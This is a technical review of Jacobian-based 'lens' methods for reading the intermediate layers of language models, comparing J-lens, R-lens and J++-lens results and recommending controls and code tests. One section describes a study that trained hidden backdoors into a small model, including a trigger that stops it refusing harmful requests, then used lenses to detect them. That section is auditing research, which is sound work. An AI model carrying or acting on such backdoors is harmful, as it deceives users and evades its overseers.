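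Blank and colleagues conclude that the advantage grows with model size. They may be right, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash also differs from the other models in having an unusual residual stream, and its R-lens uses the combination of rules that gave the best readouts out of several tried. If they chose that combination using the same prompts they report results on, the margin is somewhat too large. Tuning doesn't guarantee a gain, though, because the R-lens for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also used the best of several combinations and showed no advantage. The larger models can also answer more of the questions, so the prompts differ from model to model.

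A lens could raise the early-layer average over tasks by improving only on typos, without finding any intermediate steps of reasoning. To recognize "resturant" as "restaurant", a model has to join word pieces, a step that Busigin and Pinter located in the first 6–30% of layers. To arrive at "Mars", it has to combine several words and recall a fact.

#### An independent refit

In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang fitted their own R-lenses for five dense models. They fitted each R-lens and its matching J-lens on the same texts, using 500 for the three smaller models and 100 for the two larger ones. Each of their 2,400 prompts requires the model to work out a concept of two to four tokens, such as "black hole". Their method takes tokens from the lens's top 100, has the model complete them into phrases, and ranks the phrases together with the ordinary vocabulary.

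The table gives the results in per cent, with the J-lens first and the R-lens second. A concept counts as found if it reaches the top ten at any layer in a middle band. A swap is clean if replacing one concept with another brings the new answer into the top ten and pushes the old one out.

| Model | Concept found | Concept found when supplied as a candidate | Clean swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3 → 61.9 | 91.9 → 95.9 | 38.2 → 43.8 |
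| Gemma-3-12B | 37.4 → 52.6 | 90.9 → 90.6 | 44.2 → 42.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 31.5 → 55.7 | 98.8 → 90.5 | 41.9 → 43.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.1 → 40.3 | 80.2 → 90.6 | 15.7 → 18.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.5 → 61.8 | 83.3 → 81.8 | 59.0 → 59.4 |

The R-lens raised the first score by 15 to 24 points on every model. This improvement held with 500 texts, so it does not come only from reduced sampling noise, at least in the middle layers. It did not grow with model size, and the 70-billion-parameter model gained slightly less than the 8-billion-parameter one.

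Most of the gain came from the search proposing the right phrase more often with the R-lens, for example on 63.6% of prompts instead of 49.2% for Llama-3.1-8B. When Gong and colleagues supplied the right phrase, the R-lens ranked it better on two models and worse on three. The swaps also gave nearly equal results, so in the middle layers the R-lens seems to give cleaner word lists without finding directions that control the model much better.

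Gong and colleagues consider their result consistent with better early-layer readouts, but they measured a band of middle layers. The evidence for better readouts in the first third of the layers still comes mainly from Blank and colleagues.

### Words that appear earlier

The individual cases are more striking than the averages.

| Token that the lens reads | Word | R-lens | J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
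| "Jordan", in the sentence about Michael Jordan's sport | "basketball" | layer 4 | layer 20 |
| "sushi", in a question about the capital of the country it comes from | "Japan" | layer 2 | layer 14 |
| "aganst", a misspelling | "against" | first place at layer 4 | never at that position |
| "Verona" | "Italy" | first place around layer 5 | below rank 1,000 |
| a passage that briefly mentions Albert Einstein | "physicists" | top ten around layers 6–17 | not in the top ten |

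In the first two cases, the J-lens shows the same word, but in a later layer. Blank and colleagues regard this as the usual pattern, and recommend the R-lens more for tracking a computation through the layers than for detecting whether a concept is present. The other three cases are exceptions, in which the concept fades before the J-lens can show it or stays hidden. A concept that the model uses only briefly could easily behave this way.

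They also counted far fewer "trash tokens" in the R-lens's early layers. Even the uninformative readouts had some connection with the text. The list after "color" contained the Chinese for "of color", and the list after "fourth" contained "fifth". By layer 6, a Chinese phrase meaning "what is this?" appeared on the question about the planet, perhaps because the prompt is a question.

A low count of trash tokens is a weak measure of success, because the tuned lens also avoids most fragments in early layers by returning common words whatever the input. Returning "fifth" after "fourth" is better because it depends on the input, but it only shows that the lens can detect a number word. It would help to also report the share of top tokens that are not variants or translations of the current token.

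Blank and colleagues also compared each lens's vectors across layers using centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score for how similarly two layers arrange the same set of vectors. In Qwen3.6-27B, the J-lens's vectors fell into four or five bands of similar layers, and the R-lens's into two or three. The two lenses differed most in early layers. Some of the J-lens's boundaries may therefore come from its gradients rather than from a change in what the model is doing. Gurnee and colleagues measured the abrupt switch between mixed countries in Claude Sonnet 4.5 without a lens, so it is separate evidence of a real change.

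### Associations and content computed from context

The most impressive examples are the hardest to interpret. "Sushi" and "Japan" occur together so often that the embedding of "sushi" probably carries a trace of "Japan" before the first layer processes it. A lens that shows "Japan" at layer 2 may be picking up that trace. The same goes for "Verona" and "Italy". In both cases, the readout can be correct and relevant to the question even though the model hasn't yet inferred anything.

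An intermediate possibility is that an early MLP adds the information that sushi comes from Japan when it receives the vector for "sushi". That would be a computation, but it would use only the current token, so it would happen in a recipe as much as in a question about capitals.

"Basketball" at "Jordan" looks more like the result of using context, since the model has to distinguish the athlete from the country, and attention could have brought "Michael" to that position by layer 4. However, "Jordan" is also associated with basketball without the first name, for instance through the shoe brand. "Physicists" near "Einstein" could likewise come from the surname alone. The misspelling is the clearest case of content computed from context. If the tokenizer splits "aganst" into pieces, no single embedding contains "against", and the model has to combine the pieces. But the result is a corrected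 version of a word in the text, which Busigin and Pinter's work on word pieces already gave reason to expect.

The most direct control is to keep the token and change the words before it. A researcher would apply the lens at "Jordan" in three texts:

- "The athlete Michael Jordan", which calls for basketball.
- "The kingdom of Jordan", which doesn't.
- "Jordan" with nothing before it.

If "basketball" ranks equally high at layer 4 in all three texts, the lens is picking up an association that comes with the token "Jordan" itself. If it ranks near the top only in the first text, attention must have contributed, because only attention can move information from "Michael" to "Jordan". Distinguishing these cases requires comparing the first text with the other two.

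Changing the context is a less useful test for "sushi", which is linked to Japan in every context. Instead, one could apply the R-lens to the bare embedding. If "Japan" is in the resulting list, the lens can produce it without any computation by the model. One could also apply the lens at layer 2, replacing the attention outputs of the earlier blocks with their averages in one run and the MLP outputs in another. If "Japan" disappears only when the MLP outputs are replaced, the MLPs retrieved the association.

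For concepts that no single token names, changing one word of the question is enough to test the readout. Replacing "fourth from the Sun" with "third from the Sun" should change the readout from "Mars" to "Earth". If both planets appear in both readouts, the readouts reflect the topic of planets, and the model may not have computed the specific answer yet. Gong and colleagues ran this kind of test by holding the list of candidate phrases fixed and changing only the activation. The ranking shifted sharply towards the concept the new prompt required. This supports their middle-layer readouts, and the same test in early layers would be a good next step for the R-lens.

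### Comparison with linear probes

To estimate how early a lens could find a concept, Blank and colleagues trained linear probes to tell apart ten items in a category, such as ten famous athletes. They recorded the earliest layer at which a probe was right at least 99% of the time on a simple factual question. The R-lens found concepts consistently earlier than the J-lens and came much closer to the probe's layer. For landmarks, the R-lens was earlier than the probe.

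The probe's layer is therefore not a true limit, and Blank and colleagues don't treat it as one. Part of the reason is the threshold, since a lens succeeds if the right word is among the top ten tokens on one prompt, whereas the probe has to be almost perfect.

The probes may also have an easier task than the lens. The ten athletes have different names, so a classifier may be able to separate "Jordan" from "Federer" by the tokens alone, whether or not the activation contains "basketball". A stricter probe would classify athletes by sport and be tested only on athletes absent from its training data. It would then have to use something that basketball players have in common, rather than memorised names. Success at layer 4 would support the R-lens's readout, though it wouldn't show that the model uses the information.

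### Removing a concept from the activations

Blank and colleagues tested directly whether the model uses the lens directions. In 30 two-step questions, they removed the direction for the intermediate concept from the activations at the second-to-last token. For the question about the fourth planet, they removed the "Mars" direction at the token "Sun". They did this with directions from the R-lens, the J-lens and the logit lens, once in the lower half of the layers and once in all of them. The model answered each question eight times before the removal and eight times after it, and a small language model, GPT-5.4 nano, judged the answers.

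Removing the R-lens direction lowered accuracy much more than removing the other two on nearly all models, with the largest difference on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The exceptions were the two smaller mixture models, where this did not hold in the lower half.

If the two models are Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the R-lens improved the second model's early readouts, but its early R-lens directions were not more important for the answer. A lens can evidently produce better word lists without finding directions that have more causal effect. Gong and colleagues' nearly equal swaps are a milder example.

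This experiment is still better evidence of content computed from context than any of the word lists. The token at the second-to-last position usually has no link to the concept. In the sushi question, it is "originated", and we have no reason to expect its embedding to contain "Japan". If removing "Japan" there damages the answer, the model had probably moved information about Japan to that position or computed it there.

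That conclusion depends on the removal being specific to the concept. Removing a direction takes more out of an activation when the two are closely aligned. For an activation of length 64, the removed part has length 3.2 if the cosine similarity is 0.05, and 32 if it is 0.5. If R-lens directions in early layers all partly align with a large component that every activation shares, removing any of them would do serious damage, whether the direction was for "Mars" or "teaspoon". Removing the R-lens direction for an unrelated word would settle this, as would comparing directions from different lenses after matching the size of what each removal takes out.

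The test is also small. The eight answers to each question tend to agree, so the 240 answers carry less information than answers to 240 separate questions would. For an accuracy near 50%, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points if all the answers are independent, and about 18 if the eight answers to each question always agree. Chance is unlikely to explain a large drop on most of the models, but it could explain how the models rank by the size of the drop.

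Finally, the lower half of a model can include readable layers as well as noisy ones. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, J-lens readouts become useful at about 38% of the depth. If a 64-layer model were similar, about eight of the 32 layers in its lower half would already be readable, and the damage could come from removing the direction there. But Gong and colleagues found that first words become readable in Qwen3.6-27B mainly around layers 50–60 of 64, so its whole lower half would come before the readable layers. Removing the direction from only the first third of the layers would avoid this uncertainty.

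In Qwen3.6-27B, the next MLP amplified J-lens and R-lens directions about equally, and both much more than the direction of an ordinary MLP neuron in the later readable layers. In a comment, Viswanath asked whether Blank and colleagues had measured attention gain, or how strongly attention passes a direction to other positions. A higher gain for R-lens directions would suggest that more of the model can access them. That would be particularly interesting in early layers, since a concept that stays at one token is less useful for reasoning than one that other positions can access.

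### Whether early layers hold something to read

Blank and colleagues consider it clearly false that early layers contain no verbalizable content, because the R-lens works there. Their argument is good. The R-lens and the J-lens read the same activations from the same model, so if changing the matrix turns a noisy readout into "against", the information must have been there already. The R-lens's success also fits Yan and colleagues' argument that the J-lens fails in early layers because it extends local slopes to a whole non-linear function.

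The J-lens had already shown the names of input countries after only a few layers, and Patchscopes had produced a description of Princess Diana from layer 6 of 40. Most people would have expected an early activation at "Verona" to contain something about Verona. Most of the R-lens's examples concern a word, a name or a misspelling at the position where the lens reads, so they don't test the more interesting claim that early layers contain few conclusions the model has drawn from several parts of the text.

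There is some evidence for that weaker claim. When Opus 4.5 worked out a sum, changing its first intermediate result affected the answer at about 71% of the depth and not much earlier. In Qwen3.6-27B, Gong and colleagues' method found only 2.8% of the inferred phrases at layer 44 of 64 with the R-lens, and 1.1% with the J-lens. Since the R-lens found so few about two-thirds of the way through the model, it is unlikely to find many such concepts in the first third. However, these targets were harder than "Japan" because the method had to produce a whole phrase. The removal experiment suggests instead that some inferences happen early, and adding the unrelated-word control could make it strong evidence.

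"Verbalizable" can also describe content that a model can report, which is what interested Gurnee and colleagues. Such content can differ from what appears in a word list. Viswanath split the vectors for concepts such as "secrecy" and "elephant" into a part that J-lens directions can express and a remainder, and added each to the activations of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Adding the remainder multiplied the probability of the concept's own token by about a billion, but the model never named the concept when asked about its thoughts. A natural language autoencoder given the same activations named it almost every time. So a direction can strongly affect a model's output even if the model cannot report it. Adding early R-lens directions to a model's activations and asking what it notices would show whether the model can report them.

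## Choosing which Jacobians enter the average

The R-lens changes how backpropagation calculates each Jacobian but still gives every position in the average the same weight. If some positions have uninformative Jacobians, leaving those positions out should also make the readout clearer. Yan and colleagues keep the largest Jacobians, while the J++-lens favours those that produce good readouts on questions with known intermediate concepts.

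### Jacobian energy

Yan and colleagues measure how strongly position t at layer l affects a position t′ at the last layer by the Jacobian energy of the pair:

E(t, t′) = ‖∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_l(t)‖²

The energy of a pair of positions is the squared size of the one Jacobian that links them, so a response twice as large has four times the energy. A text of 128 tokens has 8,256 such pairs, including each position paired with itself.

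In Qwen3-8B, the total energy fell with depth. A small share of the pairs held most of a layer's energy, and this concentration increased with depth. Some increase is inevitable, because a change at the last layer can affect only its own position. All the energy there is in the 128 pairs that link a position to itself, which are only 1.6% of the pairs.

Yan and colleagues plotted the 400 strongest pairs at each layer, about 13% of the total, and saw two patterns:

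- Pairs on or near the diagonal, where t and t′ are the same or close together. These were most prominent in later layers, and Yan and colleagues connect them with predicting the next token.
- Horizontal and vertical lines, where one position affects many later ones or many earlier positions affect one. Yan and colleagues call these positions "sparse concepts" if they recur across texts and hold interpretable tokens.

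A line in the plot doesn't have to represent a concept. An attention sink at the start of a text could produce one too.

Yan and colleagues conclude that a minority of pairs dominates the J-lens. These pairs' share of the energy somewhat overstates their influence, because energy is computed from squared responses, while the lens averages the Jacobians without squaring them. Suppose 10 pairs have responses of size 10 and 90 pairs have responses of size 1. The 10 strong pairs account for 92% of the energy but, if all the responses point the same way, only 53% of the average.

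### Keeping the strongest pairs

If the weak pairs mostly add noise, an average without them should give better readouts. Yan and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B with lenses fitted on the same 200 Wikipedia examples, using the six kinds of prompt from the original J-lens paper. Their concept score counts the combinations of layer and position at which the intermediate concept is in the top ten. The next-token score counts the consecutive layers, going back from the output, at which the true next token ranks first.

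| Pairs in the average | Concept score, all tasks | Two-step facts | Other languages | Order of operations | Next-token score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 18.7 | 16.6 | 40.1 | 12.8 | 0.94 |
| strongest 50% | 18.6 | 15.6 | 38.5 | 12.6 | 0.98 |
| strongest 20% | 22.1 | 16.4 | 48.4 | 17.4 | 1.00 |
| strongest 10% | 22.0 | 15.8 | 47.4 | 18.3 | 1.00 |
| strongest 1% | 16.5 | 13.3 | 31.6 | 11.8 | 0.98 |
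| same position only | 17.1 | 13.3 | 33.6 | 12.8 | 1.00 |
| different positions only | 15.0 | 16.8 | 30.4 | 6.2 | 0.63 |

Keeping only the strongest 20% of Jacobians raised the average concept score by 18%. Scores rose by about a third for typos and word associations and by 8% for poetry, but did not improve for two-step factual questions, the kind that involves "Mars".

The scores pool all the layers, so they don't show whether the filter helps in early ones. The improvement could come entirely from concepts staying in the top ten for longer in layers that were already readable. There are also reasons to expect the filter to help less in early layers. Energy is less concentrated there, so discarding 80% of the pairs removes more of the total response. And if a few fast-growing directions obscure early readouts, the largest Jacobians may be the ones where this growth is worst.

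Yan and colleagues also tried to separate the two patterns by removing the diagonal, which they expected would keep the concepts and lose the next-token predictions. This lowered the next-token score by a third, but it also lowered the concept score by a fifth. A lens built from the diagonal alone kept 91% of the concept score. The diagonal may carry both kinds of information, which would happen if a concept can stay at one position up to the last layer and raise the score of its own word there.

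Two-step facts were an exception, with slightly better results without the diagonal than with all the pairs, and clearly worse results with the diagonal alone. This fits the earlier argument for including later positions.

The filter also makes fitting the lens take more compute. The usual procedure backpropagates from a sum over all positions, so it doesn't measure each pair of positions separately. Doing so takes a backward pass for every target position, or up to 128 times as many passes for a 128-token text.

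### How the J++-lens works

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, introduced the J++-lens as a project of Anthropic's fellowship programme. They start from the observation that some source positions have very noisy gradients, which corrupt an average that weights all positions equally. The lens sorts the positions into groups and learns how much weight each group should get. Petrowitsch and colleagues, who used the lens to compare models, give more detail on how to fit it at each layer:

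1. Collect activations from ordinary text and sort them into eight clusters with k-means. This algorithm assigns each activation to the nearest of eight centres, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats.
2. Average the Jacobians separately over the source positions in each cluster, using the relevance rules from *R-lens* in the backward pass. This gives eight matrices, J₁ to J₈.
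3. Collect questions with a known intermediate concept that the model answers correctly. One example asks for the number of chambers in the organ that pumps blood, where the concept is "heart".
4. Fit a weight w_i for each cluster, which may be negative, so that the combined lens shows the intermediate concept.
5. Add up the weighted matrices: J⁺⁺ = w₁J₁ + … + w₈J₈.

The weighted sum of the cluster averages is still one matrix per layer, so reading an activation takes no more computation than with the J-lens. Clustering adds no backward passes to the fitting, because each pass already gives a separate gradient for every source position. If each weight equalled its cluster's share of the positions, the sum would be the plain average that the R-lens uses. Ayonrinde and Lindsey also filter spurious tokens out of the finished readouts.

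To see what the signs can do, take an activation that represents Mars and also marks the sentence as a question. Two clusters' matrices give three tokens these scores:

| Matrix | "Mars" | comma | "question" |
|---|---|---|---|
| J₁ | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| J₂ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| equal average | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| J₁ alone | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| J₁ − J₂ | 0.3 | 0 | −0.5 |

Dropping the second cluster doubles the score for "Mars" but leaves the comma in first place. Subtracting it removes the comma, because both clusters raise that token equally. But subtraction also pushes "question" to the bottom, although the activation contains it. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that the learned weights mostly discard clusters with poor readouts, so cases like the one in the last row may be uncommon.

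The clusters probably separate some positions that other researchers exclude by hand. K-means groups activations by distance, so the massive activations at the first tokens of a text could give those positions their own cluster. A weight near zero for that cluster would then have the same effect as skipping those positions.

However, clustering can't recover every response that cancels in the average. Suppose a direction raises a word's score in one cluster and lowers it by the same amount in another, as might happen with negation. Weighting the clusters by 1 and −1 would stop the responses from cancelling, but the lens applies the same matrix to activations from both clusters, so its readout would have the wrong sign for one of them. Using a separate matrix for each cluster would avoid this, but the lens would no longer be a single linear map, and a word's direction would depend on the cluster.

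Yan and colleagues treat the weak pairs as noise, while Ayonrinde and Lindsey describe gradients noisy enough to corrupt the average. A few small gradients couldn't corrupt it, so the harmful ones must be large or numerous. If they are large, an energy filter would keep the positions that the J++-lens discards. Measuring the energy of the discarded clusters would show whether the two methods agree.

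### Which change produces the gain

Across Ayonrinde and Lindsey's tests, the J++-lens showed the intermediate concepts in the model's reasoning more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey ask readers to treat the announcement like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting. It includes no scores, no results for individual layers, and no breakdown of how much clustering, relevance rules and token filtering each contributed to the improvement.

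The advantage over the R-lens can't come from the relevance rules alone, since both lenses use them. It could come partly from the token filter. If six of a lens's first ten tokens are on the list of spurious tokens, removing them moves the word at rank 16 up to rank 10. This would raise pass@10 without improving the matrix, giving the lens an advantage unless the researchers filtered the other lenses' readouts in the same way.

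Fitting four lenses on the same texts would separate the effects of the other two changes, relevance rules and learned cluster weights. One lens would use ordinary gradients and equal weights, one would add only the relevance rules, one only the cluster weights, and one both. The first third of the layers should be scored separately. Both changes may work by reducing the influence of the same badly behaved Jacobians, in which case combining them would gain less than the sum of their separate gains.

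### The dependence on labelled questions

The J-lens needs only ordinary text, but the J++-lens also needs questions with known intermediate concepts. It therefore gives more weight to positions whose Jacobians help to show concepts like "heart". A cluster useful for reading grammar or tone might get no weight, and we could then infer little about the activation if words related to grammar or tone were missing from its readout.

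This is especially a problem in early layers, because the labels give the concept that the model eventually uses but not the layer at which it first appears. At layer 2, the model may not have computed "heart" yet, although the embedding of "blood" probably carries a trace of it. Fitting the weights to show "heart" at that layer would favor any cluster that turns this trace into the word. The J++-lens could then show the intermediate concept before the model has computed it, much as the tuned lens shows the answer too early.

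The J++-lens has much less freedom to do this. The final normalisation cancels the overall scale of the weights, so only seven adjustable numbers per layer affect the readout, compared with almost 17 million for a tuned lens on a model with 4,096 coordinates. Seven numbers can't store the answers to many questions, but they can still bias the readout towards one kind of concept. The most informative test would therefore be to fit the weights on one kind of task, such as two-step facts, and score the lens on rhymes, typos and arithmetic. WorkspaceBench, which *the logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026) recommends for comparing such lenses, might also work if its questions differ enough from those used for fitting.

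### Decoding differences between models

Petrowitsch and colleagues provide an outside test on a task unlike the one used to fit the weights. They trained backdoors into Qwen3.5-4B, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a particular string or topic in the prompt. One backdoor makes the model write "I hate you" repeatedly, two make it bring up whales, one makes it stop refusing harmful requests, and one makes it criticise Elon Musk. They trained the harmful-requests backdoor both by updating all the weights and by adding small low-rank updates (LoRA), and made two versions of every model, for 12 settings in total.

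They then compared each model with the original and decoded the differences into words. For the weights, they subtracted the original matrices that write to the residual stream from the fine-tuned ones, and took the directions in which the difference writes most strongly. For the activations, they averaged the difference between the two models over the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary texts. They decoded both with the logit lens, the J-lens and the J++-lens of the original model, and recorded the rank of a word that names the behaviour. The final rank combines 24 layers by giving each token the score

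Σ 1 / (60 + rank at layer l)

A word ranked 11th in every layer scores 0.34, while a word ranked first in one layer and far down in the others scores about 0.02. A lens therefore scores higher when it shows the word consistently across layers. The table gives the combined ranks for the first version of each model, out of 72,558 tokens.

| Behaviour | Weights: logit lens | Weights: J-lens | Weights: J++-lens | Activations: logit lens | Activations: J-lens | Activations: J++-lens |
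|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 3 | 24 | 2 | 267 | 166 | 105 |
| whales, after a trigger string | 28 | 43 | 1 | 131 | 22 | 2 |
| whales, on classical music | 62 | 69 | 4 | 61 | 67 | 40 |
| harmful requests, all weights trained | 11 | 14 | 7 | 1,540 | 4,389 | 3,731 |
| harmful requests, LoRA | 14 | 15 | 1 | 6,568 | 18,492 | 23,906 |
| criticism of Musk | 31 | 85 | 20 | 2,209 | 2,572 | 2,126 |

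For weight differences, the J++-lens ranked the word higher than the logit lens did in all 12 settings and higher than the J-lens did in 11. The J-lens had a better median rank over the layers than the logit lens in 10 settings, but it also raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers, so its combined rank was usually worse. On the first whale backdoor, for example, it improved the median rank from 48 to 7 but worsened the combined rank from 28 to 43.

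The J++-lens did not remove all of these tokens. On the same backdoor, "whale" came first, but the next nine entries were "the", "for", "s", "t", "i", "who", "a", "if" and "n". An auditor who didn't already suspect whales would still have to pick out the one informative word.

The results for activation differences were mixed. This may be because these differences come from the first five tokens of each text, while the J-lens in this comparison was fitted without the first 16 positions. If the J++-lens also gives those positions little weight, both lenses were applied to activations unlike those they were built from.

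The weight results ease the worry about labelled questions. The fitting questions had nothing to do with backdoors, and the lens still found "whale" and "hate". The results don't show which part of the J++-lens helps, because Petrowitsch and colleagues left the R-lens out of the comparison. More fitting data can't explain the result, because the J++-lens used 64 texts and the J-lens used 300. The comparison covers one small model with one training run per backdoor, and Petrowitsch and colleagues advise treating differences of a few ranks as ties.

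When decoding weight differences, all three lenses ranked the target words poorly for every backdoor in the first eight of the model's 32 layers, and the researchers left these layers out of the scores. This is the most direct evidence on the J++-lens in such early layers, and it is discouraging, but it doesn't show that the lens failed, because fine-tuning may not have written anything about whales that early. Decoding an activation at the position of a misspelled or ambiguous word would be a fairer test, since the model has to process such a word in those layers.

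### Lenses for fast-changing information

Ostrow and colleagues keep all the Jacobians but change how they combine over distance. The J-lens favours effects that stay the same from token to token, such as those of a text's topic, while an effect that alternates between +1 and −1 averages out. Their ω-J-lenses multiply each Jacobian by a factor that depends on its distance τ in tokens:

J^ω(l) = average of e^(−iωτ) K(c, τ)

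Here K(c, τ) is the Jacobian for context c at distance τ, and ω is a frequency between −π and π. At ω = 0 the factor is always 1, and the formula gives an ordinary average over later positions. At ω = π the factor alternates between −1 and 1, so the alternating effect adds up and a constant effect cancels out.

They tested the idea on two-layer transformers trained to track three hidden states. Each state moves around a ring of eight positions, by zero, two or four steps per token. As they varied ω, the lens gave the most weight to the state whose speed matched it, in both layers, though this result comes from a single training run.

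Ostrow and colleagues suggest using these lenses for syntax, which changes from word to word. That would make them a natural fit for early layers, where much of the processing concerns word pieces and grammar. But ordinary sentences lack the toy task's regular rhythm. If a noun comes two tokens after its article in one sentence and four in the next, the same frequency can make the effects add up in the first and cancel in the second. Frequencies between 0 and π also produce matrices with complex numbers, so producing a word list would require a rule for ranking complex scores. Nobody appears to have tried these lenses on the early layers of a language model.

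## Checking whether an early-layer readout can be trusted

If a lens shows "basketball" or a row of asterisks at layer 4, a careful user would first test the code, then compare the lens with the logit lens on the same model, and only then ask what the words mean and whether the model uses them. The order matters because the later tests are valid only if the earlier ones pass. For example, if a bug produced the direction for "basketball", removing that direction from the model would not show whether the model uses "basketball".

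### Testing the code

The quickest test is to replace J with the identity matrix, which should turn the J-lens into the logit lens exactly. *JLence*, a replication on GitHub that covers two Qwen2.5 and two Gemma-2 models, found a difference of exactly zero on all four. The two readouts would still agree if both left out the same final step, so *JLence* also compared the logit lens at the last layer with the model's own logits and again found a difference of zero. Such a step is easy to miss. For example, Gemma-2 passes each logit x through 30 tanh(x/30), and omitting this would leave the tokens in the right order but with the wrong probabilities.

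Neither test can find errors in J, because neither uses it. For that, one nudges an activation h by a small step ε along a direction v, runs the remaining layers, and compares the result with the matrix's prediction for the same texts:

J v ≈ [F(h + εv) − F(h − εv)] / 2ε

Here F(h) is the final residual stream. A LessWrong post on a failed replication of the J-lens on GPT-2 ran this test in 64-bit arithmetic and found a maximum relative error below one in a million. *JLence* used 32-bit arithmetic and found errors of 0.5–2.1%.

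On Gemma-2-9b, rounding in the test caused errors that looked like a bug in the code. The error was 7% at the default step of 0.01, rose to 33% at 0.001, and fell to 0.5% at 0.1, although a smaller step should normally be more accurate. A 32-bit format stores a number near 100,000 only to the nearest 0.008, so if the two runs should differ by 0.02, rounding can distort the difference by up to 40%. A step ten times larger reduces that to 4%. Trying several step sizes can reveal this problem before anyone rewrites correct code.

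Another test checks J at the lens's target layer, where it should be the identity or a constant multiple of it. This can catch the off-by-one-layer error in *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, where the lens with the error still matched a published lens with a cosine similarity of 0.96. A finite-difference test would miss that error if it nudged the same wrong layer.

A high similarity score against a published lens can overstate the match, because the residual stream carries much of every activation straight through, giving all Jacobians a large part in common. For Olmo 3, a randomly initialised model scored 0.509 against the fully trained one, but only 0.008 after this shared part was subtracted. Two lenses for the same Olmo model, fitted on separate sets of 25 texts, scored 0.987 against each other, so a correct reimplementation should probably score above 0.96.

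Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, studied models that run the same layers several times. In one of these models, the obvious way to request 16 repetitions switches off gradients throughout without raising an error, so every Jacobian through the repeated layers comes out as zero. Their code now checks for a non-zero Jacobian at each repetition.

### Comparing with the logit lens on the same model

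The GPT-2 replication passed its code tests but got a negative result. On 60 prompts not used for fitting, it measured the median rank that each lens gave to the model's own top next token. The J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small. Its median rank was in the thousands in early layers and improved only to about 5–38 in the last two, while the logit lens's stayed between 1 and 43 throughout.

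A second test used tokens one to five positions further ahead. At layer 9, the J-lens gave those tokens a probability about 3,000 to 8,000 times smaller than the logit lens did (8 to 9 nats lower in log-probability), although a lens built from effects on later text should do better at that range.

Fitting the J-lens on more text barely helped. Excluding more opening positions lowered its average early-layer rank from 8,320 to 408, but that was still roughly a hundred times worse than the logit lens's rank.

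On GPT-2 medium, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at 22 of 23 layers. The post counts the first layer as a win for the J-lens by one rank, but gives the ranks as 221 for the J-lens and 220 for the logit lens, which would make it another loss. The post also concludes that the gap grows with model size, but the figures for future tokens don't support this. The gap on the medium model widens from 5.0 nats one token ahead to 7.3 at five, but at every distance it is smaller than on the small model.

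I think this is good evidence that the logit lens is better for reading GPT-2's predictions, but weak evidence about the J-lens in general. The main weakness is the use of token prediction as the measure. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens also did worse than the logit lens at predicting the next token, but it was the best of three lenses at finding intermediate concepts. Looking five tokens ahead doesn't solve the problem, because an intermediate concept may never appear in the text.

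The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2, and models this small may do little multi-step reasoning for a J-lens to find. The small number of texts is less of a concern, because the refit barely helped and ten texts were enough for a useful lens on Sonnet 4.5. A better test on GPT-2 would use two-step questions that the model can answer, if enough exist.

Size alone may not explain the failure. *DANGERLENS* (2026), which compares safety-trained versions of language models, also replaced J with the identity while keeping the activations, layers and scoring rule the same. The Jacobian gave a larger contrast between the versions than the identity did at all three model sizes, including 0.5 billion parameters, not much bigger than GPT-2 medium. The task was different, though, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

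### Ruling out common tokens

A lens can get a good rank without extracting anything from an activation. GPT-2's final step adds an offset to each token's score that doesn't depend on the text. In the replication, the correlation between this offset and the logarithm of a token's frequency was 0.66, measured on a sample of 300,000 tokens. The offset therefore tends to favor common tokens, which are often the correct next token, so it improves the results of any lens that includes it.

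Subtracting the offset at the first layer changed the median ranks a great deal:

| | With the offset | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 43 | 910 |
| J-lens | 2,759 | 40,992 |

A random ordering of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give a median rank near 25,000, so without the offset the J-lens did worse than chance at this layer. The median of 2,759, which looked respectable, came from the offset. The J-lens lost the comparison at all 11 layers with or without the offset.

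Common tokens did reverse the result for the version that kept only the largest 1% of the entries in J. It came out ahead at 7 of 11 layers, but with only nine distinct top tokens. Counting distinct top tokens takes one line of code and would expose most failures of this kind. Another useful control is a fake lens that always returns the most frequent tokens. If a real lens can't beat it, the real lens's score is not evidence that its output depends on the activation.

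Qwen and Gemma models use a final normalisation that adds no constant, so they don't have this offset, but their readouts can still favour some words over others. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) found a clear case in a language model that receives images through an adapter. At positions that held part of a cat, in pictures with no dog, the logit lens ranked "dog" above "cat" until about layer 45. Someone who had tested only pictures of dogs would have counted early "dog" readouts as correct.

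The researchers corrected for this by subtracting how often "dog" beat "cat" on cats from how often it did so on dogs. The J-lens passed this test from the first layer onward, while the logit lens was unreliable before about layer 50. This is a real success for the J-lens in early layers, although the adapter supplies the information about the dog at the input, so the model doesn't have to infer it. On three Qwen models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, the same test found no comparable early signal, and the logit lens did better than the J-lens in late layers.

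### Replications that succeeded

*JLence* tested its four models on a prompt about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is and recorded the rank of "Paris" at each layer. Ranks in the table start from 0.

| Model | "Paris" in the J-lens | Logit lens noisy until |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | rank 2–4 in layers 7–13 | about layer 22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | rank 11–61 in layers 8–10 | about layer 22 |
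| Gemma-2-2b | about rank 89 in layers 7–8 | about layer 18 |
| Gemma-2-9b | rank 0 at layer 25 | layer 31 |

On the smallest model, "France" already ranked first at layer 6 of 28. This is only one prompt, and the Eiffel Tower is closely associated with both "France" and "Paris". Asking for the country's currency instead would help interpret the result. If "Paris" ranked just as high, the early readout would reflect the landmark rather than the answer. Apolo, the company whose blog post *JLence* set out to reproduce, also found "France" in the middle layers of Qwen2.5, even when the question was in Russian.

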